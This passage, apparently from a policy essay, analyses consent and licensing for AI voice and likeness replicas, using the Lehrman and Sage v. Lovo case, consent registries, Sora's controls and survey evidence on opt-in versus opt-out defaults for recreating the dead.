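Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, has no comparable rules on what a licence must contain. It protects voices, including simulated ones, and allows suits against people who distribute tools whose main purpose is making unauthorised replicas. The federal bill would override some state claims over replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, but not those that existed on 2 January 2025. Donaldson takes these to include claims under the ELVIS Act.

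Since June 2026 (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026), New York has also required advertisers to disclose when an ad contains a synthetic performer. This rule is meant to inform viewers and has no bearing on consent. Under the federal bill, a company that used someone's replica without permission could not defend itself by having labelled the video as AI.

### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice-over actors in New York, sued Lovo, a Californian company that sells a text-to-speech service. Their case shows how a voice recorded with carefully limited consent can end up as a product. This account comes from their complaint, as Judge Oetken summarised it in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025). Courts take a complaint as true when a defendant asks for an early dismissal, so no court has yet tested their allegations.

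In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" contacted Sage on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, and asked her to record what he called test scripts for radio ads. When Sage asked how he would use the recordings, he answered that they were for internal use and so would "not require rights of any sort". She asked him to confirm that they would not be broadcast, and he repeated his answer. She delivered the recordings and received $400. According to the complaint, tomlsg was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders.

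The following May, a Lovo employee using an anonymous account hired Lehrman for $1,200 to make recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that nobody would rearrange the recordings or use them for anything else, and he sent the files only after the employee agreed.

Lovo turned the recordings into two stock voices for its subscribers, "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". It also played Sage's real voice beside her clone in a pitch to investors. The actors found out when they heard what seemed to be Lehrman's voice narrating an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk*. When their lawyer wrote to Lovo in August 2023, the company replied that its use was "fully permissioned", that the voices had sold very little, and that it had removed them. The actors dispute that Lovo removed the voices, and allege that Kyle Snow had been the default voice in its software.

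Both actors were careful to ask about the purpose and get answers in writing before agreeing. A record showing only that Lehrman sold voice recordings to an AI company for $1,200 would make him look willing to have his voice cloned, but he says he would have refused had he known the real use.

In July 2025 Oetken let several of their claims go ahead. The contract claim depended on the chat messages because New York requires a signed document for agreements that the parties cannot complete within a year, and a promise never to use a recording commercially has no end date. Lovo argued that the chats were not enough, partly because they did not identify all the parties. Oetken found that the messages described the recordings, the price and the restrictions, and that a username can serve as a signature.

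Lovo also relied on Fiverr's standard terms, which let a buyer use a voice-over for any purpose except commercials and broadcast spots. Oetken held that the actors had plausibly alleged that their chats overrode those terms, but an actor who had asked no questions would have had no such chats to cite.

The second surviving claim relied on the New York statute that followed Abigail Roberson's case. The legislature had added a section on digital replicas of dead people, and Lovo argued that this meant the statute did not protect the living against replicas. Oetken rejected the argument because New York's courts had already counted computer-made images of living people as portraits, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. Giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo. The statute gives people only a year to sue, normally from first publication, but Oetken thought the one-year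 period might restart because a clone produces new recordings whenever a subscriber uses it.

A third claim concerned Lovo's promise that paying subscribers would have full commercial rights to what they made. If the actors had never consented in writing, they could sue those subscribers too, so Lovo had sold its customers a right it did not have. Any company that builds on someone else's voice model takes the same risk and has no easy way to find out what the speaker agreed to.

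Most of the copyright claims failed because copyright protects a particular recording, and the US Copyright Act expressly allows new recordings that imitate its sound. The only copyright claim to survive was Sage's, over the reuse of her original recording. The trademark and fraud claims also failed. New York law generally treats making a contractual promise with no intention of keeping it as breach of contract, not fraud. The actors could therefore argue that Lovo had exceeded their permission, but not that it had obtained that permission by fraud.

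Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, called the ruling a reminder of the hazards of not contracting properly with people who are not employees. Lovo paid $1,600 for the two sets of recordings. A proper replica licence would probably have cost more, but Lovo would have had to ask the actors whether they agreed to have their voices replicated.

Oetken dismissed the claim that training on the recordings infringed copyright, because the complaint never explained what training involves, but he let the actors file a new one. They did so on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again moved to dismiss the training claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case log, *lerhman v lovo*. A hearing was due on 16 June 2026, but Lovo first filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and Oetken paused the case on 28 May. Bloomberg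 Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. The Senate bill sets minimum damages of $25,000 per work for most companies, so a company with Lovo's assets could pay fewer than ten such awards.

The bill's licence rules would have removed one of Lovo's defences. Fiverr's standard terms do not describe how a buyer would use a replica, so they could hardly count as a licence to make one available to the public. The actors would not have needed their old messages to defeat that argument. But the rules only improve how companies ask for permission, and Lovo never asked either actor for permission to clone a voice.

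### Selling the right itself

Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Right of Publicity* (2018) that if identity is transferable property, someone else could own it, whether a manager, a record company, or a creditor the person never chose. In 2006 Fred Goldman, who had won a civil judgment against O. J. Simpson over the killing of his son, asked a California court to transfer Simpson's publicity rights to him as partial payment. The judge refused, a decision that is hard to justify if publicity rights are purely property.

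In Tennessee the right is freely assignable, so a young singer could sell hers outright. Under the federal bill, a living person could license the right but not assign it, and the committee added wording to stop it passing to others through bankruptcy, debt collection or a court order.

That deals with the Goldman case but only part of Rothman's worry. A singer could still license the right "in whole" and exclusively for ten years. During that time she might need her record company's permission to release a replica of her own voice, and the company could sue in its own name over unauthorised replicas. The requirement to describe uses specifically should narrow such a deal, though a long enough list might satisfy it and still cover nearly everything.

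Record companies have a reasonable reply, the same one Haelan made about baseball cards. A company will pay much less for a voice if its rivals can license the same voice the next day, so a ban on exclusive deals would cost singers money. Limits on transfer also override some considered choices. A retired actor might want, after good advice and without any pressure, to sell all rights in her voice for one large payment, and the bill would stop her. The time limit is therefore a compromise that lets singers earn money from exclusivity and decide again after ten years at most.

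### Clicking "I agree"

Platforms obtain most agreements online through terms of service that few people read, and a platform could add a replica licence to them. A signature requirement may not prevent this, because US law has accepted electronic signatures since 2000 and a click can count as one. Lehrman benefited from a flexible approach that accepted a username on a chat message as a signature. The same approach could help a platform whose users had clicked a box.

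Requiring a specific description protects people better. Users who accept terms allowing a platform to "modify and create derivative works from" their uploads have not received a reasonably specific description of any replica. But a platform could put a specific clause on page 40 of its terms. The California and New York laws require replica terms to be clear and conspicuous only when the company relies on the person's having had a lawyer to make a vague clause enforceable. The federal bill has no rule about where in the document the description must appear.

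The bill's knowledge requirement may make this worse. Unless it is a platform hosting other people's uploads, a company would be liable only if it knew the use was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. A company that sincerely believed its terms of service amounted to a licence could argue that it did not know the use was unauthorised. Courts might reject that argument, particularly from a company with lawyers, but an ordinary user would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

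A click is very weak evidence that someone wants a replica made, because it accepts the replica and the app together, much as a producer bundles a scan with a part. A separate screen that names the replica and its uses, and lets people refuse and still use the app, would give much better evidence of what they want at little cost to the platform.

### Uses that need no permission

Cruz told the Senate he feared the bill would catch satire from sites like The Onion, as well as the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares on social media. Some senators had raised similar concerns in committee, according to Donaldson. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at online scams.

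The text contains broad exceptions. A replica needs no licence if it appears in genuine news coverage, or in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody consistent with the public interest. A documentary or biographical film may also use a replica without a licence, as long as it does not falsely suggest that the person took part. None of these exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas. New York's older statute also exempts newsworthy uses and matters of public interest.

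The law limits a person's right to refuse a replica, however strongly they object. A senator may hate a satirical video of himself more than an actor minds an unauthorised advertisement, but the actor can forbid the advertisement and the senator can't forbid the video. This seems right, because a politician who could veto every unflattering replica would control part of the debate about himself. But it means that the replicas the law forbids are not the same as the ones people object to.

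The more serious worry is how platforms will handle complaints. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a person who wants a video removed sends the platform a notice with an electronic signature and a statement of good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and no exception applies. The platform avoids liability by taking the video down promptly. A satirist who wants it restored must sign a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary and declare under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The platform may then restore the video after at least 14 days, but it does not have to. Someone who sends a notice without considering the exceptions in good faith risks a $25,000 penalty, which should deter some bad complaints. But a joke about this week's news has usually lost its audience two weeks later, and the bill does not penalise a platform for leaving the video down.

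## Consent with conditions: how much of a person's wishes a licence can state

Where a use needs permission, the Senate bill would require the licence to describe it with reasonable specificity. But people can only be as specific as the form allows. A box marked "I agree" accepts a single answer, while a lawyer negotiating a film contract can write any sentence she likes. Most likeness schemes fall between the two. Each has, in effect, a permission language, the set of answers it accepts, which lets a person state some wishes but not others.

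Suppose a narrator would gladly let a clone of her voice read audiobooks, would accept short radio advertising campaigns, and would refuse any political use. Her consent is conditional, meaning it holds only for stated purposes, places, periods or users. Permission languages differ in how much of these wishes they could record, from nearly all to almost none.

### Three colours

The Human Consent Registry has one of the coarsest languages for stating consent. According to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*, people in the United States and the European Union enter their name, their profession and a website or social media account that identifies them. They then choose red (prohibited), yellow (permitted with terms) or green (permitted). On this description, one colour covers a person's name, image, voice and movement, so the narrator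 cannot choose green for her voice and red for her face.

Yellow is the only colour that fits someone who wants to attach conditions to the use of her voice or likeness. The Human Consent Foundation explains that the conditions may be permission, credit, payment or limits, which are very different things to ask for. An actor who only wants her name in the credits would choose yellow, and so would one who wants to vet every request and expects to refuse most of them. Counting the yellow entries would show how many people want to attach conditions, but not what the conditions are.

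The designers probably mean yellow to start a negotiation. RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* quotes the standard behind the registry. The standard attaches terms to the person rather than to any particular file, and where the terms require clearance, it sends AI systems to an outside licence server. The server or the person's agent would then hold the details. In May 2026 heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* reported that the specification was public but not yet final.

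The registry builds on an older standard, the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), which lets website owners state machine-readable terms for AI systems by choosing from fixed lists. The lists cover six kinds of use, such as training a model or feeding a page into an AI-generated answer, and five kinds of user, such as commercial or educational. Owners can also name countries. If two rules overlap, the narrower one applies, and if the same use is both permitted and prohibited, the prohibition applies.

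With fixed lists, every program reads an entry the same way. But the lists have no word for an audiobook or a political advertisement, because the committee was thinking about web pages. Someone can add terms in an extension, but programs must ignore extensions they do not recognise, so a condition that only one person thought of would have no effect on most software. Some other formats can express more. Hutiri and colleagues compare ten ways of stating preferences about online content. Several have no explicit AI options or distinguish only training, output and search, but ai.txt also covers particular actions, such as transcribing or translating a work, and TDMRep lets rights holders set out their own detailed usage policies.

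A licensing language that draws few distinctions also makes it easier for a powerful buyer to demand broad permission. The law firm Venable warns in *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) that companies controlling distribution could make work conditional on wide AI permissions, so that "allowed with terms" becomes a standard contract concession. An actor's entry in the registry would then reflect the employer's wishes rather than the actor's.

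### Sora's users, then their uses

Users of OpenAI's Sora chose who could put their likeness in videos and could withdraw that access at any time. The app first called this likeness a cameo and later a character. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could see and delete any video containing their likeness, including other people's drafts. They could also set preferences for how the copy behaved, such as, in OpenAI's example, always wearing a fedora.

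These controls rested on the assumption that someone who trusts a friend with her face will be happy with whatever the friend makes. 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* reports that users initially had almost no control over content, and that people made cameos express political views opposite to those of the person shown. In early October 2025, within days of the launch, OpenAI added a box where users could write restrictions in their own words. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, gave the examples "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary" and "don't let me say this word".

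Free text is the most expressive of these languages. The narrator could have written "no politics, no miracle cures, and nothing where I sound drunk" without anyone first having to list drunkenness as an option. But the meaning then depends on the reader. A program can easily check for a banned word, but it is much harder to decide whether a joke about the mayor's parking policy is political commentary. On Sora, the software had to decide without asking the person concerned.

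If the software had let a political video through, the narrator could have found it among the videos available for her review and deleted it. But she would never have known if the software had blocked a harmless sketch that she would have enjoyed.

By March 2026 users could also switch on a stricter set of limits that OpenAI had written. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), these restricted major changes to a person's appearance and kept the person out of embarrassing situations. Ready-made limits help people who would not have thought of a condition until it was too late, though OpenAI's idea of what is embarrassing may differ from theirs.

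The same update let users make videos from photographs of friends and family if they attested that the people shown had consented. OpenAI put tighter limits on these videos, but it recorded only the uploader's answer, and since uploaders had to say yes to proceed, it recorded no refusals. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launching it. Any restrictions that users had written applied only to that app, so they would have to state their wishes again in the next one.

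### Conditions on the parts of a request

Hutiri and colleagues propose a more structured language, which attaches consent to the parts of what a user asks for. They divide a request into three kinds of component:

- A *descriptor* is the main thing the user wants to work with, such as a photo or a song.
- A *transformation* is a change the user wants made to it.
- A *qualifier* describes the output without changing its subject, for example its length, the platform it will appear on, or whether the user means to sell it.

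In the request "Turn this image into a Ghibli anime style", the image is the descriptor and the Ghibli style is the transformation. Adding "for an Instagram post" would supply a qualifier.

Descriptors and transformations can also be generic or specific. "Anime" is generic, while "Studio Ghibli" refers to one studio that could give or refuse permission. A descriptor may instead be original, such as a song the user wrote, and the scheme then assumes the user's consent. The rights holder can specify which of these roles her work or likeness may play, and in which combinations.

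Hutiri and colleagues illustrate this with the terms under which Grimes offered her voice in a pilot partnership. Her entry lets users combine her voice with their own material, but not put it on somebody else's song. When a user asks for a version of "Rolling in the Deep" in her voice, the system declines and guides the user towards a request that her terms allow. A single traffic light could not record this condition, because Grimes allows her voice on some songs and not others.

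The narrator could use the scheme to say that her clone may read a publisher's own texts for sale as audiobooks, and that nobody may use it to revoice another actor's performance. She would still need a list of purposes to put in the qualifiers, which the scheme does not supply. Hutiri and colleagues accept that generic requests are a gap, because nobody can consent on behalf of a whole genre. Someone who asks for "a warm, middle-aged woman's voice" names no one, even if the result sounds rather like the narrator. Hutiri and colleagues also leave open what should happen when several people with rights in the same work set conflicting conditions.

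### Approving each use

A person can decide on each request as it arrives instead of predicting her answers in advance. Narrativ, an online platform for audio advertisements made with performers' voice replicas, works this way under an agreement with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. According to the union, a brand that wants a performer's voice must name the product and supply a draft of the advertisement. The performer listens to it and accepts or declines. She also sets her own price, above a union minimum, and can rule out whole categories of advertisement when she joins. If she leaves, Narrativ must delete the replica and the recordings used to make it.

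The performer judges the script that her voice will read, so she has little left to imagine. Her refusals are informative too, because each one concerns a particular product at a particular price. But when she approves a script, she may not know which programme the advertisement will interrupt or what the brand will do next month.

Approval also suits advertising better than most other uses of replicas. An advertisement is short, and the brand has usually planned it well in advance. People using a video app want a result within minutes, and people talking to a voice assistant want an immediate reply.

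### Six hundred combinations

Each category of terms added to a licensing form multiplies the combinations it covers. A form with ten purposes, five channels, four durations and three regions has 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 600 combinations. Suppose a narrator would accept audiobooks on any terms, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. She would accept advertising only on the radio and only for the two shortest durations, in any region, which adds 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. She would therefore accept 66 combinations and refuse the other 534.

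| How she answers | Questions | Errors in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | 1 | Permits 534 uses she would refuse |
| Red light | 1 | Forbids 66 uses she would accept |
| Yellow light | 1, then more for each request | None, but does not identify the 66 |
| Separate ticks for each purpose, channel, duration and region, including everything she might accept | 22 | Permits 54 uses she would refuse |
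| The same ticks, for audiobooks only | 22 | Forbids 6 uses she would accept |
| Every combination in advance | 600 | None, if she answers carefully to the end |
| Each request as it comes | 1 per request | None, but covers only what buyers ask for |

The separate ticks misstate her wishes because her conditions interact. She has no objection to advertising, social media or ten-year licences, but she objects to some combinations of them. A form with a separate tick for each feature cannot record that, and the 54 uses it wrongly permits are all advertisements on the wrong channel or for too long.

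The form could shorten the full list from 600 questions to 150 by asking for the longest acceptable duration, since anyone who accepts a ten-year licence for some use will generally accept a one-year licence for it too. But each new condition multiplies the list. Distinguishing five kinds of buyer would raise the 600 combinations to 3,000, while the number of separate ticks would rise only from 22 to 27.

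At ten seconds a question, 600 answers would take 100 minutes. Reviewing a real request might take two minutes, so 50 requests would take the same time. A narrator who expects fewer than 50 requests would save time by reviewing them as they arrive. If she answered all 600 questions in advance, at least 550 of her answers would be about uses that nobody proposed. But a popular narrator who received 5,000 requests would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to review them.

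She might not spend two minutes on each request, either. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe consent fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked for permission disengage and agree too easily. Her five-thousandth approval would then be hardly more informative than a click on terms of service, though the record would look just as detailed. If so, a scheme that asks for permission in more detail may get less information from each answer.

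Combining advance answers with later approval, as Narrativ's category filters do, can greatly reduce the number of requests a person has to review. If the requests were spread evenly over the ten purposes and the narrator ruled out eight of them, she would have 1,000 requests to review instead of 5,000, and reviewing them would take about 33 hours. Her blanket refusals might exclude one or two uses she would have liked. But most people can say quickly and confidently what they would never do, and need more time to consider the uses they might accept.

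### Why no list is complete

Even 600 careful answers would leave out most of what a buyer might do with a narrator's voice. Permission for "audiobooks" covers cookery books and crime novels, but also a politician's memoir and a guide that claims fruit cures cancer. The narrator could add a question about each of these, but a buyer would soon think of a book that none of the questions covered.

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what happens in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything, and writing down what people do foresee takes time. Some conditions, such as "only in good taste", would also be hard for a court to apply. In a 1986 paper on why firms buy one another, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out that when a full list of rights is too costly to write, one side may buy every right except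 those the contract names. They called these unnamed rights the residual rights of control.

In a likeness licence, whether unlisted uses are allowed by default probably matters more than how long the list is. If a narrator licenses her voice for "anything except politics", a games studio could use her clone as the voice of a torturer, because she never thought to exclude it. Licensing it for "audiobooks and short radio campaigns only" would prevent that, but it would also stop a museum from using the clone for an audio guide, which she might have loved. The museum can still ask her for permission, whereas she can do much less about a game that has already come out.

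Buyers can fairly complain that the second kind of licence makes them return to the narrator whenever their plans change. By then the narrator may be essential to the project and able to charge more. A studio that builds a series around one cloned voice would reasonably want some of the remaining rights in advance, and should expect to pay for them.

Pistilli and Trevelin think the difficulty is more than a matter of drafting. A surgical patient agrees to a specific procedure by identifiable people within a known period, but a voice actor who gives recordings for audiobooks cannot foresee what the resulting AI model might generate, which could include hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice. They call this the scope problem. They also describe a temporality problem, in which the link between the original permission and later uses weakens as models develop and their outputs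 spread.

Part of the scope problem seems to be about enforcement. If the actor agreed only to audiobooks, she never consented to the hate speech, even if the model can easily produce it. The company, or whoever got hold of the model, has broken her terms, and a longer list of conditions would not have stopped them. But the argument still holds for uses that do fit the terms, like the fruit cure. It also holds when a licence could later be read to cover something the person did not have in mind. A narrator who agreed to "station announcements" a few years ago probably pictured a voice reading out platform numbers. A railway could now have her clone hold conversations with passengers and argue that the licence covers it.

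People often sign incomplete contracts without much harm. A job contract does not list every task, but custom and law rule out the worst surprises, and employees can object to a new task or leave. Pistilli and Trevelin reach a similar view. Drawing on medical ethics, they suggest treating consent as a waiver of particular expectations that otherwise stay in force. A narrator who lets a publisher clone her voice for a set of books would waive, for those books only, her expectation that nobody else speaks in it. She would keep the expectation that nobody uses her voice to promote quack medicine, even if she had not written it down.

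### Three actors who disliked the results

*They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, describes three actors who licensed their likeness to companies that sell AI avatars. The actors spend half a day in front of a green screen, reading from a teleprompter and showing different emotions. Customers can then pick the face, a language and a tone, and paste in a script. AFP was looking for people with regrets, so the cases show how a licence can go wrong but not how often.

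Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, found videos on TikTok and Instagram in which his avatar, sometimes presented as a surgeon or gynaecologist, recommended lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. His contract prevented him from having the videos removed. He said, "if it was a nice advertisement, it would've been fine to me."

Adam Coy, an actor and director in New York, sold a company called MCM a one-year licence to his face and voice for $1,000. A few months later, his partner's mother found videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. The contract excluded only pornography, alcohol and tobacco, so the company could use his likeness for nearly anything else. This resembles the arrangement Grossman and Hart describe, in which one party buys all the rights a contract does not list. Coy called the videos surreal, but said the fee was "decent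 money for little work".

Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, signed a three-year contract with the avatar company Synthesia for €4,600 when he was sleeping on a friend's sofa. Someone used his avatar to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup. Synthesia said a few such videos had got past its moderators because of a gap in enforcement, and that it has since introduced new procedures.

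A restriction like Peebles's "political commentary" would have described what went wrong for Yeates quite well, but it might not have prevented it, since Synthesia blamed its enforcement and not its rules. Lee's case is harder. He had no objection to medical roles or health products, so a ban on health advertising would have excluded work he was happy to do, and a con man selling investments could still have used his face. He wanted the advertisements to be honest. He could write that in a sentence, but somebody would have to investigate each product, because the customer selling the tea would be unlikely to admit that it does not work.

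No list of purposes would have included Coy's time traveller. He could have turned the script down if he had seen it first, though given what he said about the money, he might have approved it. But script approval doesn't fit the business model. If customers had made 5,000 videos with his avatar that year and he had spent two minutes reviewing each script, his $1,000 would have come to about $6 an hour, and customers would have had to wait for him. A company that let actors approve every script would have to pay more for the avatar or allow far fewer videos.

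All three actors would probably have chosen yellow on the Human Consent Registry, and a developer would have learned that they were open to offers. That is useful to know about millions of people, and only a very simple question is likely to reach that many. Ticked boxes would have made it easy to count how many actors accept advertising or refuse politics, but Lee's answers would have been misleading because there was no box for honesty. Written restrictions would have come closest to his actual wish, but they would have been hard to count or compare. Approvals would have shown what each actor thought of real scripts, but only the scripts that customers chose to send.

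Sora let people delete videos of themselves even if they had not foreseen those videos. Under a rule like that, Lee could have removed the lemon balm tea video on the day he found it, but other people had already seen a surgeon with his face recommend the tea.

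## Silence, defaults and people who cannot be asked

Simon Lee, Adam Coy and Connor Yeates had at least signed something. Most people never sign a licence, join a registry or send a refusal, so whether others may copy them depends on a default. An opt-in rule is a guess that a silent person would say no, and an opt-out rule is a guess that they would say yes. A living adult who learns that the guess was wrong can usually say so, but the dead cannot, and small children cannot for years.

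### How much a default changes

The guess would matter less if people with firm views reliably spoke up. Researchers at Columbia Business School pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, and found that preselecting an option shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average, enough to turn an even split into roughly three to one. But *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) points out that many studies found no effect or a reversed one. It also notes that the effect shrinks when people take longer to decide, but people rarely spend long on a consent box.

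*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports an experiment with cookie notices on news websites in which 36.1% of participants changed their consent decision from one design to another. Changing the default altered the odds of consenting by a factor of about two, and making one option harder to reach altered them by a factor of about 2.6. Participants reported feeling more in control when the notice obstructed one option, so asking users whether a form left them free to choose may not reveal much.

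Organ donation is the best-known example. In Germany, where donors must opt in, 36% of people have registered. In Austria, which presumes consent, the figure is 99.5% (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, 2025). As *Nudging to donate organs* explains, most people often do nothing under either system, so the gap does not show that Austrians are nearly three times as willing to donate.

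Güntürkün and colleagues also compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people a year, which could easily be due to chance. Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%, apparently because people believed the new rule had solved the shortage. All six countries at first let families override presumed consent, so hospitals were probably still asking families.

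### A survey about recreating the dead

In August 2023 a researcher funded by Seoul National University asked 222 American adults, recruited online, about a fictional woman called Catherine who dies in a car accident in her twenties. Her grieving friends see an advertisement for a service that would recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures, and they do not know what she would have thought of it.

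Participants first rated, on a five-point scale, how socially acceptable it would be for the friends to go ahead. They rated it again assuming Catherine's parents had agreed. Next they said whether they would agree if they were Catherine, and then if they were her parents. Finally, about half, chosen at random, read that Catherine had agreed while alive, the others read that she had refused, and everyone gave a final rating.

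| What participants knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her wish is unknown | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.6% |
| Her wish is unknown, but her parents agree | 27.0% | 16.2% | 56.8% |
| She had agreed | 57.9% | 16.7% | 25.4% |
| She had refused | 2.8% | 8.3% | 88.9% |

Because people were randomly assigned to read Catherine's yes or her no, the gap between 58% and 3% is good evidence that her own wish mattered to them. The researcher could not afford a control group that gave two ratings without learning her wish, so the study cannot show exactly how much her yes raised the ratings or her no lowered them. Some people may change an answer just because they are asked twice.

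Participants treated an unknown wish much more like a refusal than like consent. The parents' agreement raised the share who found the plan acceptable by only about a third as much as Catherine's own agreement did. When participants imagined being Catherine, 27.9% would have agreed and 58.6% would not. When they imagined being her parents, 16.7% would have agreed.

The sample was small and excluded the roughly one in three people who failed a comprehension question. An android ordered by friends is also an unsettling example. People might feel differently about using a clone of a narrator's voice to finish the audiobook she was recording when she died.

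### Comparing the two rules

The researcher also built a simple model of the two rules. Let *b* be the net benefit a person expects from her own digital resurrection, which is negative if she dislikes the idea. Let *e* be the cost to her of recording her wishes, perhaps in a will. Under opt-in, she records a yes only if *b* is greater than *e*. Under opt-out, she records a no only if *b* is below −*e*. If recording a wish takes $50 worth of trouble, someone who would pay $30 to avoid being recreated records nothing under either rule, so opt-out lets others recreate her.

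The rules lead to different outcomes only for people whose *b* lies between −*e* and *e*. Let *Y* be the share of people who would record a yes under opt-in, and *N* the share who would record a no under opt-out. Let *S* be the total net benefit of recreating everyone in between, counting what their relatives gain or lose as well. Then:

welfare under opt-in − welfare under opt-out = *e* × (*N* − *Y*) − *S*

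Opt-in is the better rule when the result is positive. If most people dislike the idea, *N* is larger than *Y*, so opt-in saves people trouble. *S* is probably negative, so opt-in also prevents replicas that do more harm than good.

*S* could be positive if relatives gained a great deal. The researcher thinks this unlikely, because relatives who respect a person's wishes would not gain much from something she disliked, and relatives who badly wanted a replica could pay her to agree. But few families are likely to negotiate this before a death, and nobody can afterwards.

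In the model, only people with mild preferences stay silent, so each wrong guess does little harm. In practice, people with strong views also die without writing them down. If only one in ten of those whose wish differs from the default records it, however strongly they feel, the survey's shares give these results. They exclude the 13.5% who were neutral, since neither rule would wrong them.

| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
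|---|---|---|
| People who record a wish | 2.8% say yes | 5.9% say no |
| People who stay silent | 97.2% | 94.1% |
| People treated against their wishes | 25.1%, wrongly barred | 52.7%, wrongly replicated |

With the same population, a company using opt-in could report that 97% of people had not agreed to replicas, while one using opt-out could report that 94% had not objected.

Opt-out makes about 2.1 times as many mistakes as opt-in. The two rules do equal harm if barring a replica that someone wanted is about 2.1 times as bad as making one that someone did not want. The one-in-ten assumption doesn't affect this ratio, as long as it applies equally to both groups. Opt-out would make fewer mistakes than opt-in only if more than about 57% of objectors registered.

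For most people, going without a replica they would have wanted is probably a smaller loss than having one they did not want, because it leaves them as they were, while an unwanted replica attributes words to them that they never said. An actor who hoped her replica would support her children after her death might disagree. The researcher suggests that celebrities, who can earn money from replicas, may view them much more favourably than the public does, so a default that suits most people could suit performers badly.

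The percentages also assume that somebody wants to replicate every silent person. Actual mistakes affect the few people others want to copy, many of whom are famous and dead.

### Sora's three defaults

When OpenAI launched Sora on 30 September 2025, the app had a different default for each of three groups. Living people had to opt in to being depicted, through the cameo controls. Owners of copyrighted characters had to opt out, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports that OpenAI would not accept a blanket request covering all of a studio's works. Anyone could make videos of dead public figures, as Futurism notes, although OpenAI had promised to block depictions of public figures.

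If a default is a guess about people who have not answered, it is easiest to justify when they could easily have answered. Film studios have lawyers who can read a notice and reply, yet within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" (Altman, in *Sora update #1*). OpenAI took longer to offer controls over the likenesses of dead people, who could not answer at all.

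Sora users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes how OpenAI blocked videos of him in mid-October, after his estate complained. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that their families should ultimately have control. Representatives of other dead people could ask for the same treatment. The default therefore still allowed videos of dead people, and a family had to know about the videos and the option to object before it could change anything.

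Robin Williams, another of the dead people on Sora, had left instructions. Williams, who died in August 2014, had passed the rights in his name and likeness to a charity through a trust that restricted their use for 25 years, according to CBS News' *Robin Williams restricted use of his image for 25 years*. Videos of him still flooded social media in 2025, and his daughter Zelda wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want". He was one of the few people who record their wishes, and news outlets had reported on the document. But a video app does not search trust deeds, so an opt-out rule can fail even people who opt out, unless someone is responsible for finding their refusals.

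Opt-in did not work perfectly either. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and OpenAI then tightened its filters, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*.

### The case for opt-out

Supporters of opt-out can point to the uses that opt-in would prevent. Altman wrote that many rights holders were excited about "interactive fan fiction", in which fans make new scenes with characters they love. Few fans would write to a studio for permission first. But an excited studio can opt in, and Altman hoped to make the product so compelling that many would. The loss is more serious when nobody can answer for the person depicted. For example, opt-in would permanently bar a tribute to a comedian who died in 1950 and has no traceable heirs. A rule narrower than opt-out could allow such uses after a genuine search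 for relatives, and it wouldn't need to cover people whose daughters have publicly asked for the uses to stop.

Asking also costs money, and a small developer might never launch if it had to find thousands of heirs. But opt-out only shifts the work to families. If 10,000 families each wanted to keep a dead relative out of 50 apps, they would have to send 500,000 requests. Under opt-in, each company would need to ask only about the people its users wanted to depict. Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency opted their clients out of Sora (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*), but most families have no talent agency to do that for them.

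The free-expression argument behind the Senate bill's exceptions for satire and commentary is stronger, and it doesn't depend on guessing what silent people want. OpenAI's statement about King fits this argument less well, because the company defended free speech and then gave estates a veto. Bernice King replied that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech". Under either default, somebody has to look at a video to judge that.

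### Estates that answer for the dead

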